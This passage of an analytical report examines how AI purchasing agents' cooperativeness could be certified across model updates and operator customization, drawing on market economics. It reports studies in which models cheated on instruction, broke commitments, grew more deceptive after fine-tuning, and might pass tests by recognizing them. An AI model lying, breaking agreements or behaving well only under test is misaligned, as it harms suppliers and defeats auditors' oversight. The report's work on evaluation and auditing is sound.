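| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 70.4% → 71.5% | 90.4% → 92.8% |

Average cooperation changed by more than ten percentage points in eight of these ten updates, falling in five and rising in three. It stayed roughly the same in the two Claude updates.

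Only the smaller models show the steady fall in cooperativeness at OpenAI and the steady rise at Google that Affonso describes. Cooperativeness fell and then mostly recovered in OpenAI's full-size models, and it fell in Google's Pro model. A tester therefore can't predict the next version's behaviour by extending a company's trend.

Two of the paper's figures need correcting. The "33-fold" fall in cooperation at OpenAI is between the smallest models of each generation, a Mini in one case and a Nano in the other. From Mini to Mini, the fall is eightfold. The paper's warning that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often is also wrong. By the paper's own figures, defection rises from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double. That increase would still seriously harm a supplier that relied on the older model.

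Comparing models from different rows is riskier. Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials for each pairing. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each. The partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was in the larger group, cooperated in about 50% of the rounds it could respond to, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6's partners. Both models mostly returned cooperation and punished defection, so Opus would look more cooperative even if the two responded to their partners in the same way.

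After the first round, Haiku cooperated about 37% of the time and Opus about 68%. We estimate that if Haiku had kept its own responses to cooperation and defection but met partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, closing almost half the gap. This estimate is rough, because a partner's behavior depends partly on the model's. But it suggests that testers have to use the same partners in a re-test as in the original test, or at least report the agent's responses to cooperation and defection separately.

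### The last order in a contract

A supplier should also look at the final round, when a player can defect without risking punishment. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56% of ninth rounds and 57% of tenth rounds. Affonso cites experiments in which people cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round.

Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, while Gemini builds trust and then exploits it. He admits that Opus may instead not be reasoning about the last round. The second explanation fits the data well, since Opus's 57% cooperation rate is about what we would expect from a player that kept copying its partners and ignored the end of the game. Some of those partners were programmed to defect, so Opus had no reason to cooperate with all of them.

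A supplier could trade happily with an agent like Gemini 3 Pro for nine monthly orders and then lose heavily on the tenth. Because the last round makes up a tenth of the score, a 54-point drop there lowers the average by only about 5 points.

An update can also change last-round cooperation while barely changing the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differ by only 2 points on average, but last-round cooperation rose from 32% in 4.5 to 59% in 4.6. An auditor who compared only the averages would have missed this. The change favoured the supplier, but a later update could lower last-round cooperation.

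### Different tests, different trends

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used four newer models to partially replicate an earlier team's experiment on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got different results. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into short programs. Twelve simulated agents then used these strategies against one another, and successful attitudes spread until all twelve shared one. The main result is how often each attitude took over in 500 runs.

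Whether a result survived a model update depended on the mix of attitudes the twelve agents started with. When there were four agents of each attitude, cooperation won as often with the newer models as with the older ones. It won in 49% of runs for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 53% for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini. When eight of the agents started out aggressive, cooperation's share of wins rose with the update, from 24% to 47% for Claude and from 19% to 38% for OpenAI.

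The improvement for Claude also depended on the prompt. It disappeared when each model first criticized and rewrote its own strategies, and cooperation then won 22% of the time with both versions.

These figures are weak evidence of what a model would choose to do, because the prompts told it which attitude to give each strategy. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones, so cooperation may have won partly because the model was bad at writing aggressive strategies. The 500 runs also reuse the same 75 strategies, and a new set might have given different results. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini mixes a change of version with a change of size, much as the 33-fold figure does.

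Zúñiga Bolívar found that cooperation held steady or improved in OpenAI's models, whereas Affonso found that it collapsed in OpenAI's small models. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a study by the original team in which newer models made outcomes worse in populations of hundreds of agents. The three studies used different models and measures, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but a good result on one study's test would not let an auditor skip the other two.

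Updates also change what agents buy. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which an agent sees eight products and picks one. While they were writing, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, so they reran part of the experiment with the same products. One fitness watch's market share fell by 25 percentage points, and the best-selling office lamp and toilet paper changed. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row of the page, but the official release favoured the top row, where a product's odds of being picked were about 1.8 times those of an identical product below.

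Affonso cites this work as evidence of similar instability, but the figures he quotes are for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, which come from different companies. The two Gemini versions are better evidence. Choosing a lamp isn't a test of cooperation, but a supplier could similarly lose the factory's orders after a model update, even if its prices and service stayed the same.

### Changes under the same name

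A supplier can tell from a new version number that something has changed, but a provider can also alter a model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways, including further training, hidden instructions and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money.

Allouah and colleagues checked for such changes by repeating their early August 2025 shopping experiments about seven weeks later. They found no significant drift in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown significantly.

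A cheaper way to watch for changes is to track the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next word, which some providers let users see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested a single word every hour from each of 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve their models, and looked for shifts in these probabilities. In a little over four months, it found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two of the providers declined to give details when asked, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

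Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that runs an open-weight model can alter its own copy, even though the published files don't change.

Watching one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method that repeatedly gives the model test questions. The cheaper method was also at least as accurate on a benchmark of known changes. However, an auditor can't use it to determine whether a change affected cooperation. Moving the model to other hardware, for example, might shift the probabilities without changing how the agent treats suppliers. Some providers also don't reveal the probabilities.

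*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, recommends testing behaviour continuously, because monitoring software that tracks only errors and delays will miss this sort of drift. Its example is a travel assistant that stops following an instruction to list non-stop flights first. A purchasing agent that starts to break one promise in fifty would be just as hard to notice, since each broken promise would look like an ordinary business problem.

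### How many games does a re-test need?

Suppose the certified version cooperated in 70% of games and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of independent games needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.7 and *p*₂ is 0.6. This gives about 350.

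Thirty-five games of ten rounds each would not give an auditor enough data, because rounds within a game are not independent. A single early defection can affect all the later rounds. If the rounds were independent, Claude Opus 4.6's average for a ten-round game would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. In Affonso's data, it is 34. With that much variation, ten rounds carry about as much information as two independent ones, so the auditor needs about 180 ten-round games per version. Some of the variation comes from differences between partners, so the auditor could use fewer games by giving both versions exactly the same partners.

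The frontier models in Affonso's study each played between 56 and 90 cooperation games. With 80 games per model, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Claude Opus's measured score rose by 1 point between versions 4.5 and 4.6, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 12, so this is weak evidence of stability.

An auditor's standard should require the re-test to rule out a fall in cooperation of more than, say, 10 points. If a new version passed whenever the auditor found no significant fall, a developer would benefit from a small, sloppy re-test. If the true cooperation rate is still 70%, ruling out a 10-point fall takes about 330 independent games per version, and even then an unchanged agent would fail one re-test in five by chance. Cutting this to one in a hundred takes about 770 games per version. The auditor should also compare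 each new version with the one that originally earned the certificate. Otherwise, five updates that each lower cooperation by 2 points could all pass, even though the total fall is 10 points.

These checks are inexpensive if the test is a simple game. Claude Opus 4.6 cost Affonso about 15 cents per trial, so 180 games would cost under $30. Checking the last round requires the full 350 games, because each game has only one last round, and would cost about $54.

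Re-testing takes more work when failures are rare or the test is realistic. To detect an increase in broken promises from 1% to 2%, an auditor needs to give each version about 2,300 chances to break a promise. Anthropic's office market produced at most 372 such chances in a week with 69 participants, so each re-test would need at least six markets of that size. If the model changes every few weeks, the auditor would be testing almost constantly.

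A cheap re-test can show that the score is the same, but not that it still predicts conduct in real trade. The new version may be better at recognizing the test or may have been trained on its scenarios. Someone would have to compare test scores with market conduct again from time to time, even if not for every version.

### How other industries certify products that change

Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls, ties each certificate to a specific version and configuration of a product. When the product changes, its developer analyses the likely effect on security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. A major change requires a re-evaluation, which can reuse parts of the earlier one.

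Makers of AI-enabled medical devices can include a "predetermined change control plan" in their application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

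The method used for firewalls would probably work badly for cooperativeness, because it depends on an expert judging what a change will affect from a description of it. An engineer can often do this for a firewall, where a new menu has nothing to do with the part that blocks traffic, but nobody can yet do it reliably for a language model. Training a model to write better code might also change how it treats its partners, even if the developer honestly considers the change minor, so the auditor has to test the updated model.

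The FDA's method fits better because the parties agree on the test before anyone knows the result. The developer can't choose an easier test after a bad update, and the auditor can't raise the pass mark. But the FDA also expects the manufacturer to say what it will change, and "we will replace the model with a stronger one" is too vague for that. A plan for cooperativeness would have to specify the re-test without specifying the change. The decision would then depend entirely on the re-test, and existing tests may not be good enough for that.

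### A certificate for a model that changes every few weeks

The simplest rule is to certify only one dated snapshot of the model. This works well for a factory that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because an auditor can confirm at any time that the files haven't changed. It works less well for a hosted model, because the factory has to trust the provider not to alter the snapshot and can't keep using a version that the provider withdraws. Google retired the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash before Allouah and colleagues had finished their paper.

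A certificate for a hosted model therefore needs rules for what happens when the model changes. The rules for the purchasing agent might look like this.

1. The certificate names the snapshot and includes a set of word probabilities, or some other fingerprint, that shows when the model has changed.
2. The auditor checks the fingerprint every day. Any change suspends the certificate, whether or not the provider has announced it.
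3. The auditor then runs the agreed re-test with fresh scenarios. A pass restores the certificate for the new version and a failure revokes it.
4. The certificate expires after a short term even if the fingerprint never changes.
5. A public register shows whether the certificate is valid, and the supplier's agent looks it up before each deal.

The fingerprint should be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to only one re-test, while a missed change could leave the supplier exposed for months. Expiry protects against changes the fingerprint still misses. At the pace recorded in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a little under 40% of endpoints would change within a year, but only about 4% within a month. Without monitoring, a one-year certificate for a hosted model would therefore be hard to defend, while a one-month certificate might be acceptable.

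If the model changes every four weeks and a re-test takes three days, suspending the certificate during each re-test leaves the agent without a valid one about 11% of the time. The auditor could avoid this by testing the new version before the switch, but the developer would have to provide early access and the provider would have to keep the old version running until the result is in. A small factory has little power to demand either. The same rules would have to cover changes the factory itself makes to the agent's instructions and tools.

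Revoking an agent's certificate does not help a supplier who has already relied on the agent. Suppose that in March the purchasing agent promises to buy brackets every month until September, and the supplier hires staff to make them. In May, the developer updates the model. The new version finds the promise in the agent's records and has to decide whether to honour it, although a different model made it. If the new version fails its re-test in June, other suppliers will see the revocation in the register, but this supplier will still have the extra staff to pay and may lose three months of orders.

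Affonso, Zúñiga Bolívar, and Allouah and colleagues tested each version from a fresh start, so their results don't show whether a new model keeps its predecessor's promises. An auditor could test this quite easily by having the old version play the first five months of a trading game and make commitments for the next five. The new version would then take over with the same records and receive a better offer in month six.

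## Does a result survive customization by the operator?

A fingerprint can show that a developer has replaced the model behind the purchasing agent, but not that the factory, as the operator, has rewritten the agent's instructions. The factory can make substantial changes within a few hours and without anyone's permission.

| Setting | Example | What the developer of a hosted model can see or limit |
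|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Open 30% below the last price | Receives them with every request and can train the model to refuse some |
| Persona | A friendly colleague or a ruthless buyer | Same as for instructions |
| Goals | Lowest cost or steady supply | Sees a goal only if the prompt states it |
| Memory | The last three orders or the last three years | Sees what the scaffold sends, but not what it leaves out |
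| Tools | Email, price databases, a payment system | Sees a tool's description, but not what the tool really does |
| Permissions | Human approval for orders above £10,000 | Usually sees nothing, because the factory's own software enforces them |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Training on past negotiations | Can inspect the training data or refuse to offer it |

If the factory runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer sees none of this. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that even developers who try to anticipate such additions can't predict every way others will use their models. They are concerned with dangerous capabilities, and think that most systems built on a leading model don't meaningfully extend what it can do. Dispositions seem easier to change than capabilities. In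 the Concordia contest, different scaffolds around one model were enough to separate the best agents from the worst, and a single sentence can sometimes change whether an agent lies.

### Telling an agent to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which a person sees ten die rolls and earns one cent for each spot they report. Anyone can earn more by falsely reporting sixes. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent to report for them. The researchers gave these instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them.

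*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that GPT-4 complied with instructions to cheat outright 93% of the time, compared with 42% for human agents. Köbis and colleagues then gave 55 such requests to four models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. Compliance was lower in a second task, where under-reporting income took money from the Red Cross, at 61% for GPT-4 and 26% for people.

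Humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. GPT-4's score on an honesty test would therefore have depended mostly on whether the person who wrote the prompt told it to be honest or to cheat.

Köbis and colleagues also tried three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, based on values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic claim for their models; a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest; and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each one either in the system message, where operators usually put standing instructions, or at the end of the person's request. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in all six cases, while the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request.

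The warning that worked best was specific to the task, which complicates certification. Someone would have to list the lies a purchasing agent might tell, and the certificate would have to specify the ban's exact wording and its place in the prompt.

An operator may get an agent to lie without asking it to. In an earlier experiment, people set the agent's dial anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose full accuracy, although 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The agent was a simple program, so this is evidence about people, not language models. But it suggests that a rule against instructing an agent to deceive would miss many operators, who would just ask for profit and leave the method to the agent.

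The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Köbis and colleagues note that the tasks also have no social component. The agent never deals with a supplier that could catch it cheating or refuse to trade with it again.

### Personas and memory

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) suggests that an auditor can't tell from reading an operator's instructions whether they make the agent less cooperative. It gave five models a cooperative or a selfish persona and varied the size of the payoffs. Qwen and Grok cooperated substantially more under the selfish persona at every payoff size. Gemini and Claude also did so when the payoffs were small fractions of a point, but they cooperated less under it when the payoffs were larger. In many of these cases, an auditor who approved the cooperative persona would have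 picked the less cooperative agent. The experiment doesn't identify why the selfish persona had these effects.

The format of a prompt can matter as much as its content. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) changed only the format of a persona prompt, and cooperation between two agents changed by 76 percentage points. Both agents used the same format, so each was also reacting to the change in the other, which may have magnified the effect. Still, a factory could make a similar change by accident while tidying up its prompts.

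The effects of well-meant additions are no easier to predict. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to imagine themselves in the position of the person they were judging. How this changed their judgements depended heavily on the model.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that an agent's memory setting can determine whether it cooperates. The table shows average cooperation in two of the paper's games by the number of past rounds the agent could see. The models answered without reasoning first.

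| Model | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, first game | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, first game | 99% | 95% | 85% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, second game | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% | 67% |

The 67% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 47 points, so two were probably almost fully cooperative and the third barely cooperative. If the factory extended such an agent's memory from three orders to five, a certificate based on tests with three orders would be worthless.

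Settings can also affect one another. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 versions of open-weight models from seven families, taken at different stages of training, and reports that long memory harms cooperation more after later training. An auditor who tested memory's effect on the original model might therefore have to test it again after fine-tuning.

### Training on the deals that closed

A factory might fine-tune its agent on its most successful negotiations without intending to make it dishonest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested something similar on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches for a product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Another language model checked the new pitches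 against the product descriptions.

| Model | Misleading pitches before | After training on winners | After training on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 57% for Qwen. That increase amounts to about five more misleading pitches among 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. In the paper's headline, they also pair a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

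The wider pattern is stronger evidence. El and Zou ran the same experiment on election messages and social media posts, and harmful content increased in nine cases out of ten. Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, too large a change to dismiss, though Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The increases occurred even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. So fine-tuning for success can probably make an agent less honest, but its effect on sales pitches was small and would be hard for an auditor to detect.

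Ordinary benchmarks may not help the auditor either. *You Only Align Once* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to cooperate and retested its other abilities. Its maths result changed by one question in 1,319, and its overall coding score didn't change. Yet when four of the fine-tuned agents joined a public goods game, the average contribution of the unmodified agents rose from 58.5 to 73.4. Fine-tuning an agent to cooperate less might be just as hard to detect from outside.

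### A hard bargainer with a floor

The factory may quite properly want a tough agent, so a certificate can't simply forbid every instruction that lowers cooperation.

Instructions seem to affect how agents bargain. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times over purchases, leases and job offers. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often and left the other side with a better impression. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less for themselves and dominant agents claimed more. A tester who counted agreements would prefer the warm agents, even though a factory that already has many willing suppliers might reasonably prefer the dominant ones.

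Anthropic found a much weaker effect in Project Deal. Sellers who asked their Claude agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but their initial asking prices were also about $26 higher. After accounting for this, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. The two results may not conflict, because the contestants spent days refining their instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees gave theirs in an interview of under ten minutes. With only 69 participants, Anthropic could also have missed a moderate effect.

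An agent might be able to bargain hard and still cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total in bargaining games, regardless of how often they cooperated elsewhere. But it also reports that Claude models, which include the most cooperative in the study, demanded 32% to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. There may therefore be some link between demanding less and cooperating more.

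A certificate could leave pricing decisions to the factory and cover only conduct that no instruction may change. For the purchasing agent, these minimum requirements might have two parts.

- The agent makes no false statement of fact that the supplier could rely on, such as an inflated forecast or an invented rival offer. It may refuse to reveal its highest price. The standard would have to decide whether "this is my final offer" counts as a lie when it isn't final.
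- The agent keeps the agreements it makes, or ends them on the terms they provide. This can't cover an agreement that is unlawful, such as price-fixing, or one that the agent had no authority to make.

Current models don't reliably meet the second part even without pressure from an operator. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three models in six games, and how often each model broke its commitments ranged from almost never to almost always, depending on the game. Most of the broken commitments were planned, since the agent's private notes described the move beforehand. GPT-5.2 was an exception in one game, where only 4.5% of its broken commitments were planned. An auditor would therefore have to test the floor in many situations as well as under many instructions.

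### What developers promise

Developers' published rules contain some of the minimum standards that should survive customization by an operator. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its models should behave, says Claude should help those it works for while avoiding deception. According to Anthropic's *Claude new constitution*, honesty should generally come first when it conflicts with helpfulness to operators and users.

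OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models to obey users and the businesses that build on its models, except in specific categories (OpenAI, April 2025 edition). *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, describes a relatively small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults. If honesty towards a supplier is only a default, the factory can switch it off.

Some of the more specific protections apply to users, and the supplier's agent is not a user. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, a forum post, quotes a rule that operators may limit Claude's help but may not turn Claude against the users it is talking to. For other parties' agents, it quotes a rule to be courteous if they are courteous too. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes a ban on denying being an AI to a user who sincerely asks. The supplier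 would have to rely on the general duty of honesty, which doesn't settle whether an agent must keep an agreement that the factory tells it to drop.

Even a clear rule only describes what the developer is aiming for. In the die-roll task, most models kept cheating after a reminder based on their developers' stated values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of them, but it long predates the 2026 constitution. To find out whether current models follow the rule, someone would have to test them under hostile instructions.

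### Two hundred cases for one model

Suppose an auditor chooses 10 sets of instructions, 5 sets of tools and 4 partner populations, which makes 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 cases for one version of the model. The factory controls only the instructions and tools, so the 200 cases cover 50 configurations, each paired with all four partner populations. Adding three memory lengths and two fine-tuned variants would raise the total to 1,200 cases.

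Testing 200 cases in a simple game is affordable. At 180 games per case and 15 cents per game, it would cost $5,400. Testing realistic trades in which lies are rare would cost far more, and testing would have to start over after a model update.

The auditor could save money by starting from one standard case and changing one setting at a time, which takes only 17 cases. But this could miss harmful combinations, because the effect of a persona can depend on the stakes, and the effect of memory can depend on the training. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of settings, which would take 50 cases here and miss only problems that need a particular combination of all three settings.

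A harder problem is that operators will write instructions that aren't on the auditor's list. If 5% of the instruction sets that factories write would make the agent lie, ten sets chosen at random would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of them. The auditor would need 59 sets for a 95% chance of including at least one. A deliberate search for bad instructions should find them faster. An auditor could borrow from *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), which kept a game the same and wrote its personas in seven ways, including one that made an industrialist a profit-maximizing executive.

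The worst result can also overstate how often the agent breaks its promises. If the agent's true rate is 2% in all 200 cases, and each case tests 500 promises, the worst case will show close to 4% by chance. The auditor should repeat the worst few cases with fresh scenarios before failing the agent.

### Who holds the certificate?

An auditor could certify the model's default settings, a permitted range of settings, the worst case found, or each deployed agent. Depending on which is certified, the natural holder of the certificate may be the developer, the operator, or an agent vendor, a company that builds a ready-made purchasing agent on someone else's model and sells it to factories.

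| What the auditor certifies | Cases in the example | Natural holder | Who should answer for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default | 4 | Developer | Developer, until the operator changes something |
| A permitted range, such as 3 instruction sets and 2 toolsets | 24 | Agent vendor | Vendor inside the range, operator outside it |
| The worst case found | 200, plus a search for bad instructions | Developer or vendor | The holder, if any covered setting breaks the floor |
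| Each deployed agent | 4 per agent | Operator | Operator |

Certifying the default instructions is easy, but the supplier learns very little from it, since almost every factory will change them on the first day. Certifying a permitted range of settings is more useful if the vendor's software prevents the factory from going outside that range. This restriction fails if the factory also has a free-text box, where a buyer could type "tell them we have a cheaper offer".

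A worst-case score would suit a supplier that knows nothing about the factory's settings, but it makes sense only for the floor. An operator can tell an agent to reject every deal, so any agent that follows instructions would have a worst-case score near zero for cooperation in general.

Certifying each deployed agent is most accurate, but a thousand factories would need 4,000 cases, and each factory would need a new test whenever it edited its prompt. For most factories, it would probably be better for the developer to certify the model's minimum cooperativeness under hostile instructions and for the vendor to certify a range of bargaining styles above that minimum. A factory that wants a style outside the range could pay for its own test.

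If the agent lies anyway, the supplier can't easily tell whether the cause was the model, the vendor's template or a sentence the factory added, and it has a contract only with the factory. The simplest rule would make the factory compensate the supplier in every case, and let the factory recover the money from the vendor or developer if it had stayed within the certified settings. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for such agents don't exist yet, so the companies would have to put this rule in their contracts.

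The factory would then need proof of which settings were running, which even an honest operator may not know. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) describes live economic games in which the researchers' own agents departed from their design three times, for 54 minutes, about 32 hours and 94 minutes. In the longest case, a setting meant to fix one agent's negotiating behaviour never took effect. The same programming error caused all three failures. The researchers now replay recorded inputs through the live system and check that it delivers the intended message under the intended policy. An auditor could require the same check of a certified agent and keep the log where the factory can't edit it.

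## What keeps developers from showing buyers that their agents cooperate?

Tests, re-tests and tamper-proof logs cost money, and a developer has little reason to pay for them unless a certified agent earns more than an uncertified one. Two economists worked out much of this problem in the 1970s, in separate studies of used cars and job applicants.

### How a single price drives out the better agent

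Suppose half of the purchasing agents on the market are cooperative. Suppliers value dealing with a cooperative agent at 10 and with an uncooperative one at 4, but they can't tell which is which. Suppose also, for the moment, that suppliers pay for the agents. They would then pay at most the average, (10 + 4)/2 = 7, for any agent.

If a cooperative agent costs 8 to provide, its developer loses 1 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers then learn that only uncooperative agents are left, and the price falls to 4. A developer that can provide an uncooperative agent for 3 still makes a profit. Nobody sells cooperative agents, even though each sale would have created a gain of 2, the difference between the buyer's value of 10 and the cost of 8.

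Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made this argument about used cars, where the owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't. He includes the honest trade that disappears in the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose.

In this example, cooperative agents could stay on the market if they made up two thirds of it, since buyers would then pay the average value of 8. But a developer would be tempted to switch to uncooperative agents, because at that price it would earn 5 on each one and nothing on a cooperative one. Akerlof explains that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. In a market of 100 agents, making one more agent cooperative raises the average value by 0.06 and costs its developer an extra 5.

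The outcome can be worse when quality varies by degrees. In Akerlof's model, the quality *x* of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car should be sold. At a price *p*, however, only owners of cars worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

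The argument assumes that a cooperative agent costs more to supply than an uncooperative one. If both cost 3, the cooperative agent's developer would earn 4 at the pooled price and stay in the market, though it would earn nothing extra for the quality. There seems to be no published estimate of the real difference, which would include the cost of training and testing and the profit the agent's owner gives up when the agent doesn't lie. Claude models were among the most cooperative in Affonso's games even though there was no trusted label to reward their developer for it, so developers evidently have other reasons to build such models. But a developer that earns less from them has to rely more on those other reasons.

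### Why "our agent is cooperative" isn't enough

The developer of the better agent could try to prove its quality. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that a signal can separate good types from bad ones only if it is easier for the good type to send than for the bad type.

His example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who can't tell them apart. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5, a less productive worker who meets it keeps only 0.5 after the cost of education, so he prefers the wage of 1. A more productive worker keeps 1.25, so he gets the education. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example.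 Raising the requirement within that range costs the more productive workers more without giving the employer any new information.

Printing the sentence "our agent is cooperative" costs every developer the same tiny amount. If suppliers believed the claim and paid 10, the developer of an uncooperative agent would gain 6 by printing it. Every developer would therefore print it, and suppliers would learn to ignore it.

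A certificate can work in this market only if it costs the developer of a cooperative agent less than 2 per agent, which is that developer's whole profit at a price of 10, and costs the developer of an uncooperative one more than 6. A test with a fee for each attempt might do this, but a flat fee can't. If cooperative agents pass 90% of the time and uncooperative ones 20%, a developer that retakes the test until it passes needs on average about 1.1 attempts for a cooperative agent and 5 for an uncooperative one. Any fee between 1.2 and 1.8 per attempt then meets both conditions.

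If uncooperative agents pass the test 40% of the time, no fee can separate them from cooperative agents. These prices require cooperative agents to be more than three times as likely to pass, and even one that always passed would be only two and a half times as likely. An uncooperative agent that recognizes the test and behaves well during it could easily pass 40% of the time. The certifier could make a lucky pass harder to get by limiting retakes or publishing failures. A fixed audit fee may also separate big developers from small ones instead of cooperative agents from uncooperative ones, because the fee per agent is small for a developer with a million customers and large for one with fifty.

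A guarantee meets Spence's condition more directly. Suppose each developer pays the supplier 1 for every promise its agent breaks. If a cooperative agent breaks one promise over the period and an uncooperative agent breaks ten, the guarantee costs the cooperative agent's developer 1 and the other developer 10. Akerlof lists guarantees first among the institutions that counteract hidden quality, which they do by moving the risk from the buyer to the seller. Someone would still have to decide which promises the agent broke.

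He also lists brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying less in future. Brand names work less well for cooperativeness, because a supplier cheated by a purchasing agent is not the developer's customer.

### The supplier benefits and the factory pays

When a factory buys a purchasing agent, much of the benefit of the agent's cooperativeness goes to suppliers, whereas the person who buys a good used car gets to drive it.

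With the same numbers, a cooperative agent costs the factory 5 more than an uncooperative one (8 instead of 3) and is worth 6 more to the factory's suppliers. Even if better measurement showed everyone exactly how cooperative each agent was, a factory that cared only about its own costs would buy the uncooperative one, so hidden quality is only part of the problem.

A trusted label would, however, let suppliers pay for an agent's honesty. A single supplier could offer the factory a discount of between 5 and 6 for using a certified agent, and both companies would gain. This is harder with ten suppliers, because each gains only 0.6 from the agent's honesty and at least nine would have to give up most of their gain to cover the extra 5. A supplier that offered no discount would still receive honest forecasts, so the suppliers face a social dilemma themselves, in which each has a reason to leave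 the discount to the others.

A buyer might still want the label in three situations. The first is when it expects to deal with the same partners repeatedly. In the monthly bracket trade, each side earns 2 points more per month when both are honest than when both mislead. If a believable label prevented three months of mutual distrust at the start of a relationship, the factory would gain about 6 points. After that, the supplier can judge the agent by its record, so the label is most valuable to companies that often change partners.

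A marketplace could also admit only certified agents. This avoids the suppliers' dilemma, because every buyer has to pay for the label before it can trade. The marketplace's owner may find this worthwhile if honest buyers attract more suppliers. But Akerlof warns that institutions like this can concentrate power, and an owner that decides which agents count as cooperative could use the rule to keep out a rival's agents.

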